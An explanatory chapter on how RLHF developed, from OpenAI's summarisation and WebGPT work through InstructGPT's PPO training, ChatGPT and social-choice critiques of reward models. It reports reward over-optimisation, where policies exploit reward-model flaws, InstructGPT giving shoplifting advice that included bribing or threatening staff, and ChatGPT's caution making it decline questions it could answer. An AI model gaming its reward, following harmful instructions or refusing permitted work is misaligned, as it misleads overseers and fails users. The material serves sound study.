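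The model's performance on news articles was stronger evidence that it had learned something general, because it had received no feedback on them. Labellers gave its summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7. A model of the same size trained by SFT on Reddit scored 4.41. One trained by SFT on news summaries scored 5.40, but its summaries were much longer, at about 300 characters compared with the feedback model's 175. When scores were corrected for length, the feedback model's summaries rated above the human-written ones. An article's first three sentences scored higher than every system, at 6.23, but they were also the longest entry.

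The learned reward also worked better than ROUGE, the formula researchers had long used to score summaries. ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from SFT models, but only about 50% of the time on summaries from the feedback model, which is no better than chance. The reward model agreed with them 62% of the time on the same summaries. Training towards ROUGE also stopped improving summaries sooner, and at a lower level of quality, than training towards the learned reward.

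### Optimising too hard

The reward model could detect some subtle errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that actions were attributed to the wrong person, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. It did worse on other tests. It scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice in only 58% of cases. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher less often than people preferred it.

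A policy will find such gaps if it is optimised hard enough. To test how much optimisation is too much, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with a smaller β each time. A smaller β penalises drift from the reference model less, so each policy moved further from it as training raised the score. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones.

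At first, the summaries improved as the reward model's score rose. Then their quality levelled off and fell while the score kept rising. Eventually the scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences, meaning that people tended to prefer the lower-scoring summaries. The summaries were best when their predicted reward roughly matched that of the top 1% of human-written ones. Beyond that point, the reward model had few good examples to learn from, which may be why its scores became unreliable.

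An extreme policy, with a KL divergence of about 250 compared with 18 for the finished model of that size, wrote strange summaries. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", described harm to his fitness "both personally and academically", and ended with swearing and a plea for help. Summaries of posts about a flatmate's rent and about old scars used many of the same phrases, misspellings included. The policy had learned a style that the reward model overrated and applied it to everything. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, whereas GPT-2 had collapsed into noise without a penalty.

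This was an early demonstration of over-optimisation in a language model, and later researchers measured how it grows with training. It also clarified the role of the KL penalty, which limits how far a policy can move to exploit the reward model's mistakes but does not correct them. Somebody still has to choose β, and the reward model's score is a poor guide because it keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, so new human judgements were needed to find where to stop.

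### Tasks that labellers find hard to judge

In 2021 OpenAI tried two tasks where outputs are much harder to check than a summary of a Reddit post. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. The model had to quote supporting passages, so labellers could check whether the sources backed a claim without researching it from scratch. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. Their best system used no reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Labellers preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. They also preferred them to answers from a model trained only to imitate the demonstrations in 68% of comparisons. PPO beat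 the same imitation model in 58%, perhaps because it exploits errors in the reward model more easily. But relying on quotations also meant that the model was rewarded for citing sources that labellers found convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, put a simple form of Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modelling into practice. Their model summarised a book in short passages, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until it had summarised the whole book. Labellers judged each step against only the text the model had received, so they didn't have to read the book, which would have made each label more than 50 times as expensive. The team also made the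 comparison with demonstrations that was missing in 2020. On short passages, 10,000 demonstrations plus 10,000 comparisons gave better results than 20,000 demonstrations, and comparisons took a third of the time to collect. The summaries of whole books were on average well below human ones and often read like lists of events. Labellers who read 40 popular books published in 2020 gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and just over 15% a 5. Some mistakes came from dividing the book into passages. In *Pride and Prejudice* a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which could see only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage.

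## How InstructGPT was trained, 2022

InstructGPT had to handle whatever a customer typed, from requests for advertising copy to questions about code, whereas OpenAI's summarisation models had only one task. Ouyang and colleagues kept the overall method of the summarisation work and applied it to versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Most of the new work went into the prompts, the labelling and the details of training.

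### Where the prompts came from

The team needed examples of instructions, but GPT-3's customers seldom wrote them. They usually gave the model a pattern to continue, such as a list of baby names that stopped at number three. Labellers therefore wrote the first prompts. Some prompts were any task the labeller thought of, some were an instruction with several worked examples, and others were based on uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API, the service that lets customers' software call its models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers to these prompts produced the first InstructGPT model, which OpenAI released in beta in early 2021.

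Most of the prompts then came from customers using that model in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. A notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The team removed prompts that had the same long opening as another prompt, kept at most about 200 per customer, and filtered personal information out of the training data. It also put each customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set, so no model could do well on the test by learning one customer's habits.

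The prompts went into three datasets:

| Training stage | Prompts by labellers | Prompts by customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

About 46% of the API prompts in the reward model's data were requests for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas and 8% were chat. Over 96% of the data was in English.

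The SFT total overstates how varied that dataset was. A labeller might write one instruction, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet, with several worked examples. Software then made several training prompts from it by holding out a different example each time. Many of the demonstrations were also very short, with half of those for labeller-written prompts at 18 tokens or fewer.

### Forty labellers and their instructions

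OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Customers' prompts could touch on sensitive subjects, so candidates first took a screening test. They flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers checked how often these judgments matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7. Finally, they were asked for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this last question to select a team that could cover many areas.

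The team looked for at least 75% agreement and a score of 6, but the final choice was subjective. A test like this makes labels more consistent, partly because it selects people who already share the researchers' judgments. The labellers still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

For each prompt, labellers had to work out what the customer wanted, and they skipped the prompt if they could not tell. They rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the outputs, allowing ties.

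Labellers were instructed to favour outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but these aims can conflict. When they labelled the training data, they put helpfulness to the user first, so the reward model learned that priority. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about.

The researchers put helpfulness first in training because a model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and they had not decided which ones. Toxic text does harm in a chatbot but can help someone building a toxicity filter. A model that learns to refuse may also start refusing innocent requests. They left these decisions to later work, and InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could cause harm.

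The evaluation instructions allowed labellers to prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, labellers were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

### Learning from demonstrations and rankings

The SFT models were trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations. Their loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, which is normally a sign to stop. But people preferred the outputs of models trained for longer, and those outputs also received higher reward model scores. The team therefore chose among SFT models by reward model score. The models that went on to PPO had only two passes of SFT, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

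To train the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Most outputs came from SFT models and some from earlier PPO models. Ranking K outputs produces K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. The 33,000 prompts therefore gave at least about 200,000 comparisons before the team removed ties.

These comparisons overlap heavily, since each of nine outputs appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model was trained on the same output in up to eight separate updates and overfitted within a single pass through the data. They fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single item in a batch, so that they contribute to the same update. This also takes less computing, because the reward model can score each output once instead of once per comparison.

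The loss for a prompt is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over its pairs:

loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the output that the labeller ranked higher in a pair and y_l is the other one. Suppose a labeller ranks four outputs, and the reward model gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 in the same order. There are six pairs:

| Gap in score | Number of pairs | Loss for each pair |
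|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.049 |

The losses add up to 1.24, so the mean is about 0.21. If the reward model ranked the middle two outputs in the wrong order, the mean would rise to about 0.37. Without the averaging, a prompt with nine outputs would contribute six times as many terms to the loss as a prompt with four.

### A small judge for a large model

The team used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train all three sizes of policy, including the largest, which had 175 billion. They had also tried 175-billion-parameter reward models, which could predict labellers' choices slightly better but were less stable in training. These larger models would also have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO, which uses a second network of the same kind, the value function. In early experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably at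 a wide range of learning rates and led to equally good policies. Using the same reward model throughout also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

The reward model started from a version of GPT-3 that had already been trained on public question-answering and reasoning datasets. Ouyang and colleagues say they chose it mostly for historical reasons, and they found that starting from plain GPT-3 or an SFT model worked about as well. The number of passes over the training data mattered more, and they made only one because further passes quickly caused overfitting.

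### PPO for text, step by step

PPO involves four networks: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the value function. For InstructGPT, each round of training went like this:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of 512 prompts.
2. The reward model gives each finished answer a single score.
3. Software deducts a KL penalty at each token.
4. The value function predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come.
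5. Subtracting this prediction from the reward that actually follows gives the token's advantage.
6. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable, within a limit. It also adjusts the value function to predict better.

In step 3, each token's reward depends on how far the policy and the reference model disagree about it:

reward for token t = −β log( π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens) )

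Each token receives a deduction for drift, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the deductions add up to the whole-answer penalty that OpenAI had used since 2019. Splitting the penalty by token lets the algorithm attribute the drift to specific tokens.

Suppose an answer has three tokens and the reward model gives it 1.5. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. The predictions in this example are made up:

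| Token | Log of probability ratio | Reward | Reward from here on | Predicted | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.02 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.70 | −0.24 |

After two tokens, the value function predicted a total of 1.70 from the rest of the answer, but the actual total was 1.46. Training therefore makes the third token less likely, even though the answer as a whole did better than the value function first predicted. In this way, PPO turns one score for the whole answer into a separate training signal for each token. These signals are only as good as the value function's predictions, which it has to learn from the same scores, one per answer.

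Predictions also make training steadier. If training used the raw reward, an ordinary answer to an easy prompt might be reinforced more strongly than an excellent answer to a hard one. Lambert shows that subtracting a prediction that does not depend on the chosen token makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update. InstructGPT used a refinement called generalised advantage estimation, which also accounts for how the prediction changes from one token to the next. In the table, the prediction rises from 1.20 to 1.70 after the second token, so this method would give that token more credit.

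The limit in step 6 is what distinguishes PPO from simpler methods. The policy changes with every update, but the answers in the batch came from the policy as it was at the start of the round. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote it. It then maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where A is the advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of the range.

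If the first token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it and now has 0.13, ρ is 1.3. Its advantage is 0.44, so the two terms are 0.57 and 0.53. PPO uses the smaller one, 0.53, which stays the same if ρ rises further, so the token gives training no reason to raise its probability again. If the third token's ratio had also risen to 1.3, the terms would be −0.31 and −0.29. PPO would use −0.31, which still depends on ρ, so training would continue to lower that token's probability. Clipping therefore limits how far an update moves a probability in the right direction, while still letting training correct a move in the wrong direction.

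The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from a fixed reference model, while clipping limits how far it moves from the policy at the start of the current round, a baseline that is reset each round.

In each round of InstructGPT's training, the team split a batch of 512 answers into eight groups of 64 and made one update with each group. At the first update, ρ was 1 for every token, so clipping had no effect. By the eighth, the policy had been updated only seven times since generating the answers. Training used 256,000 answers over 500 rounds, so each prompt came up about eight times.

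### Mixing in pretraining text

Plain PPO made the models worse at some standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP, two sets of questions about written passages. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues kept training the policy on some of GPT-3's original pretraining text during PPO. They called this version PPO-ptx, and it is the one they usually mean by "InstructGPT". It maximises

E( r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ) + γ E( log π(z) )

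The first average is over customers' prompts x and the policy's answers y, and the second is over passages z of pretraining text. The reference model is π_SFT, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty, as before. The new coefficient, γ, sets the weight given to predicting pretraining text, and setting it to 0 gives plain PPO. Lambert describes the added term as keeping the model close to a dataset, whereas the KL penalty keeps it close to another model.

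The team used γ = 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote. In tests on the smallest model, values of 20 or more restored the lost performance on SQuAD and DROP. Raising γ lowered the reward model's scores, but 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes. Labellers' ratings hardly depended on the exact value of γ. They depended more on β, and were poor when it was 0 or 2 and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02.

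The team also tried to preserve old abilities with a stronger KL penalty. They tested this on the smallest model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference and β as high as 2, a hundred times the usual value. Performance on the two tests still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason for the incomplete recovery is that the KL penalty only measures drift on the policy's own answers to customers' prompts, so it does not directly protect abilities that those prompts rarely require. Pretraining text covers a much wider range.

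The pretraining term had limits too. When the team trained the smallest model for twice as long, its results on both tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Pretraining text also contains toxic passages, so training on it may bring back behaviour the labellers had marked down. Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering the text first.

### The cost of training

Ouyang and colleagues report computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second.

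| Training run, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 |
| SFT | 4.9 |
| PPO-ptx | 60 |

SFT and PPO-ptx together took less than 2% of the computing used for pretraining. That figure covers single runs and leaves out the labellers' pay and the experiments, but the researchers write that the total cost was still a fraction of GPT-3's. Another company with a large pretrained model could therefore afford to copy the method, provided it could organise the labelling.

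### What later developers kept and dropped

Most models still go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning, but the sources and amounts of data have changed. Lambert compares InstructGPT with Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, mostly written by other AI models, and about a million preference pairs. It then added a short stage of reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks.

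By 2026, some developers trained several specialist models, each with its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then trained one final model to imitate them all. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *S2T-RLHF* that PPO is still the most common algorithm for training against a preference-based reward model. They say a key reason training is often unstable is that each answer gets a single score. Several teams have tried giving every token its own reward, but Chen and colleagues argue that this can make the instability worse. Labellers' preferences are noisy and apply to whole answers, so dividing the score very finely can amplify the noise. Their method divides the score first among sentences and then, within limits,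 among the words of each sentence. In their experiments, this made training more stable, and the models matched people's preferences about as well as those trained with competing methods.

Many newer algorithms don't use a value function. Instead, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the others'. In one version, if four answers score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first has an advantage of 2, because the other three average 0. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whereas PPO tries to distinguish between tokens. Dropping the value function saves the memory another large network would use. It also avoids the problem of learning to predict value, for which Lambert notes that researchers have not established best practices. GRPO, the best-known algorithm of this kind, keeps PPO's clipping.

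Developers have mostly dropped the pretraining term. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 talk, Lambert lists it among measures that they added to stabilise one setup and usually removed in the next generation of models.

The KL penalty has lasted longer. It remains part of the standard objective when a reward model supplies the reward, but developers are dropping it when they train agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The developers of GLM-5, another Chinese model, removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. When Lambert and colleagues trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0. Agents need the penalty less because they learn largely from automatic checks, which are much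 harder to over-optimise than a reward model.

For these agents, the gap between the policy in training and the version that wrote the answers, which clipping addresses, is the bigger problem. In InstructGPT, that gap was at most seven updates. Developers now often generate answers and train on them at the same time on separate machines, and a single task can take more than 20 turns. Even with identical parameters, the text-generation and training software can give the same token slightly different probabilities. In Lambert and colleagues' terminal experiments, training was stable when tasks took fewer than five turns and became more unstable beyond ten. Some newer methods, including those used to train GLM-5 and Kimi K3, replace PPO's clipping with a rule that leaves a token out of the update if its two probabilities differ too much.

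## What InstructGPT showed and whose preferences it learned

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT mainly by having labellers compare its answers with those of other models on a test set of about 3,200 customer prompts. For each model, the team measured how often labellers preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, a useful baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. Earlier in the project, labellers had also marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the answer.

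Customers had written these prompts for an early InstructGPT model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. It also tested GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, an opening passage meant to get the model to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening, and the team used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score.

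### A small model beats a large one

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points), or 71% (±4) when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. Supervised fine-tuning alone did better than prompting, and PPO did better still. Results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

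OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. The small model had not become more knowledgeable than the large one. The post also announced that InstructGPT had become the default model on OpenAI's API. OpenAI trained the versions customers got on the same human feedback, but with a slightly different method from the published one.

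The team also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks written as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models did worse than the SFT model, which was trained on only about 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues' main explanation is that public datasets are weighted towards tasks that software can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

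InstructGPT could sometimes follow kinds of instructions that were rare in its training. It answered questions about code and wrote a French story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece. When asked for the same story in Swedish, it wrote mostly in English but kept calling the frog "the groda". The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred.

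### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some tasks, such as summarising a text, call for an answer that contains only information from the input. On these tasks, GPT-3's answers included made-up information 41% of the time, compared with 21% for InstructGPT's.

The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, is less clear. An automatic scorer rated 25% of GPT-3's answers and 69% of InstructGPT's as both truthful and informative, but two of the test's creators warned Ouyang and colleagues that it exaggerated the gains, and the team relied on human ratings instead. They describe the improvement as small but significant in one place and as roughly a doubling in another. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

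For toxicity, the models continued passages that ranged from innocent to offensive, and a program scored the results from 0 to 1. These are the averages for the largest models:

| Instruction before the passage | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but no less toxic without that request. Human raters confirmed both results. When the prompt asked for abuse, InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3. It had become better at following both kinds of instruction.

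InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. The team used pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, a pronoun or a name, and checked how evenly each model divided its probability between them. They measured this by entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. On one set of pairs, CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3 and InstructGPT scored almost the same, 0.410 and 0.413. When told to be respectful, they scored 0.362 and 0.243, so InstructGPT looked more biased. However, entropy measures how certain a model is, whether or not its choice fits a stereotype. The researchers found no clear pattern in the results.

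### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave as intended can make it worse at other things, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that if the safer version of a model is less capable, people have an incentive to use the less safe one.

The table gives scores for the largest models when the prompt contained no worked examples. PPO-ptx is the version that was also trained on pretraining text to limit the drop in performance.

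| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions needing arithmetic or sorting) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning (PPO-ptx) recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, but it hardly helped on DROP. With a few worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and came within two points of it on DROP, so the model had kept much of the ability but needed examples to show it. SFT alone accounts for most of the fall on DROP, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause.

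### Socks, pumpkins and shoplifting

InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened because few of the training prompts contained false premises. The model also sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Labellers had been told to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model may have learned to reward hedging in general. InstructGPT also performed poorly on prompts with several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

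The researchers thought a possibly more serious fault was that the model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 only produced more questions of the same sort. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of advice that included switching bar codes and bribing or threatening an employee. This answered the question better, and labellers had put helpfulness first when they ranked the training data.

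### ChatGPT

OpenAI applied the same method to conversation in ChatGPT, released in November 2022. It started from a model in its newer GPT-3.5 series (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue form. To collect comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It then trained the model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

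ChatGPT handled some false premises better than InstructGPT. When a prompt said that Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT wrote that Columbus died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted to the modern US. It also refused some harmful requests, though not reliably.

OpenAI traced several of ChatGPT's remaining faults to its training. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Demonstrations could also mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, which may differ from what the trainer knows. ChatGPT was wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. When a question was ambiguous, it usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking.

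### Whose intent?

OpenAI described this work as aligning AI systems with human intentions. Ouyang and colleagues were more exact in their paper, writing that the method aligns a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

Labellers could infer a user's intention only from the text of the prompt. They did not know who had written it or where the answer would appear, and they marked the intent of about 8% of test prompts as unclear. The writer was often a developer building a product for other people. A developer might want a chatbot that keeps people on a website for as long as possible, which may not be what those people want.

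Labellers then judged the answers by their own interpretation of the prompt, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Of the roughly 40 labellers, 19 answered a survey about themselves. About three-quarters of these respondents were under 35, nearly 90% had a degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%).

An agreement rate of 73% could mean very different things. Two labellers picked at random would agree that often if every comparison split the labellers 84% to 16%, which would suggest a steady minority view. They would also agree that often if everyone gave the same answer on 46% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest, which would suggest that about half the comparisons were too close to call. The training data could not show which was nearer the truth, because the team saved money by collecting only one label for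 most comparisons.

The team checked that it had not fitted the model to a few individuals' tastes. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The preferences therefore carried over to similar workers, but the second group came from the same two hiring companies, so this is weak evidence about people in general.

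The researchers' intentions also shaped the data, through the screening test, the instructions and their answers to labellers' questions about difficult cases. They changed the order of priorities between training and evaluation, so labellers had to judge the same kind of answer by a different standard.

Other people had no direct say. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish data workers, developers, end users and indirect stakeholders, such as a patient whose doctor uses a language model to take notes. The shopkeeper in the shoplifting example is an indirect stakeholder. The model was aligned in the sense that its answer served the user's intention, but the answer went against the shopkeeper's interests.

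### What one score does with a divided group

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, but the minority cares far more. The majority values A at 1 and B at 0, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 10. Averaged over all labellers, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 4.

If 60% of labellers choose response A and 40% choose response B, a reward model trained on their choices learns only from that split. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of A. The gap would be the same whether the minority preferred B slightly or strongly.

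Reinforcement learning can then turn this narrow lead into a near-monopoly. The policy that exactly maximises the reward minus the KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β). If the reference model was equally likely to give A or B, the odds of A become e^(0.41/β) to 1:

| β | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | about 58 to 1 |
| 0.02, as in InstructGPT | about 600 million to 1 |

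Real training stops far short of this optimum, but it moves the model toward it. If 60% of labelers prefer one kind of answer, the model can end up giving that kind nearly every time.

With more than two answers, the reward model no longer simply follows the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when the reward model's input leaves out something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing, the learned scores rank answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that a labeller prefers it to another of the answers.

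The proof is short. At the point where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives

average over z of P(y preferred to z) = average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The left side is the Borda count of answer y, where z stands for the answers y might be compared with. The right side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. The result assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry's.

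A third answer, C, is a clumsier paraphrase of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each of the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.6 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.7 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.2 |

B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues think this sensitivity to near-duplicates is especially dangerous for language models, which easily produce many versions of the same answer. How often each version appears depends on how the answers are sampled as much as on anyone's preferences.

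Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives labellers an incentive to misreport their preferences. Suppose C is instead an answer that everybody considers the worst. If the 40% honestly rank the answers B, A, C, then A's count is 0.8 and B's is 0.7. If they pretend to prefer C to A, A's count falls to 0.6 and B wins.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. A minority need to know about it to see how they could afford college. Training on everyone's comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, even though this benefits most users only slightly and seriously harms the rest.

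Borda count does tend to favour answers that most people find acceptable, which protects against a small group with extreme wishes. Critics say it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the scores rank answers by average value if the hidden differences between people amount to the same kind of random noise for every answer. That may be roughly true of summaries, but it clearly fails for the Pell Grant example. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

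Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared the best achievable average value with the average value that a method delivers. In the worst case, the ratio of the first to the second grows at least exponentially for RLHF and DPO with how sharply people's choices follow their preferences, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a majority of comparisons. Its worst-case ratio grows only in proportion to that sharpness, and no method has a better guarantee. These worst-case results don't show how much an ordinary chatbot loses.

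### Learning from people who disagree

One remedy is to ask more kinds of people and record who they are. In the PRISM dataset (2024), which covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries, preferences depended on the person and the context. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), which discusses PRISM, raises a problem that a larger sample cannot solve: a method can take diversity into account and still select one target answer, even where several would have been acceptable.

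Another approach keeps the disagreement in the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A to B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range is a warning that people may have judged the answer by different standards.

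They tested this on data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer made this mistake for 13% of jailbreaks when answers were compared by the bottom 1% of their ranges. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. These results are encouraging, but the team did not train a chatbot with either reward model.

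Doubling every mean and every standard deviation in the formula for Φ changes none of its predictions, so comparisons alone cannot determine how wide the ranges should be. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes adding coarse quality labels to set the widths, though this requires extra labelling.

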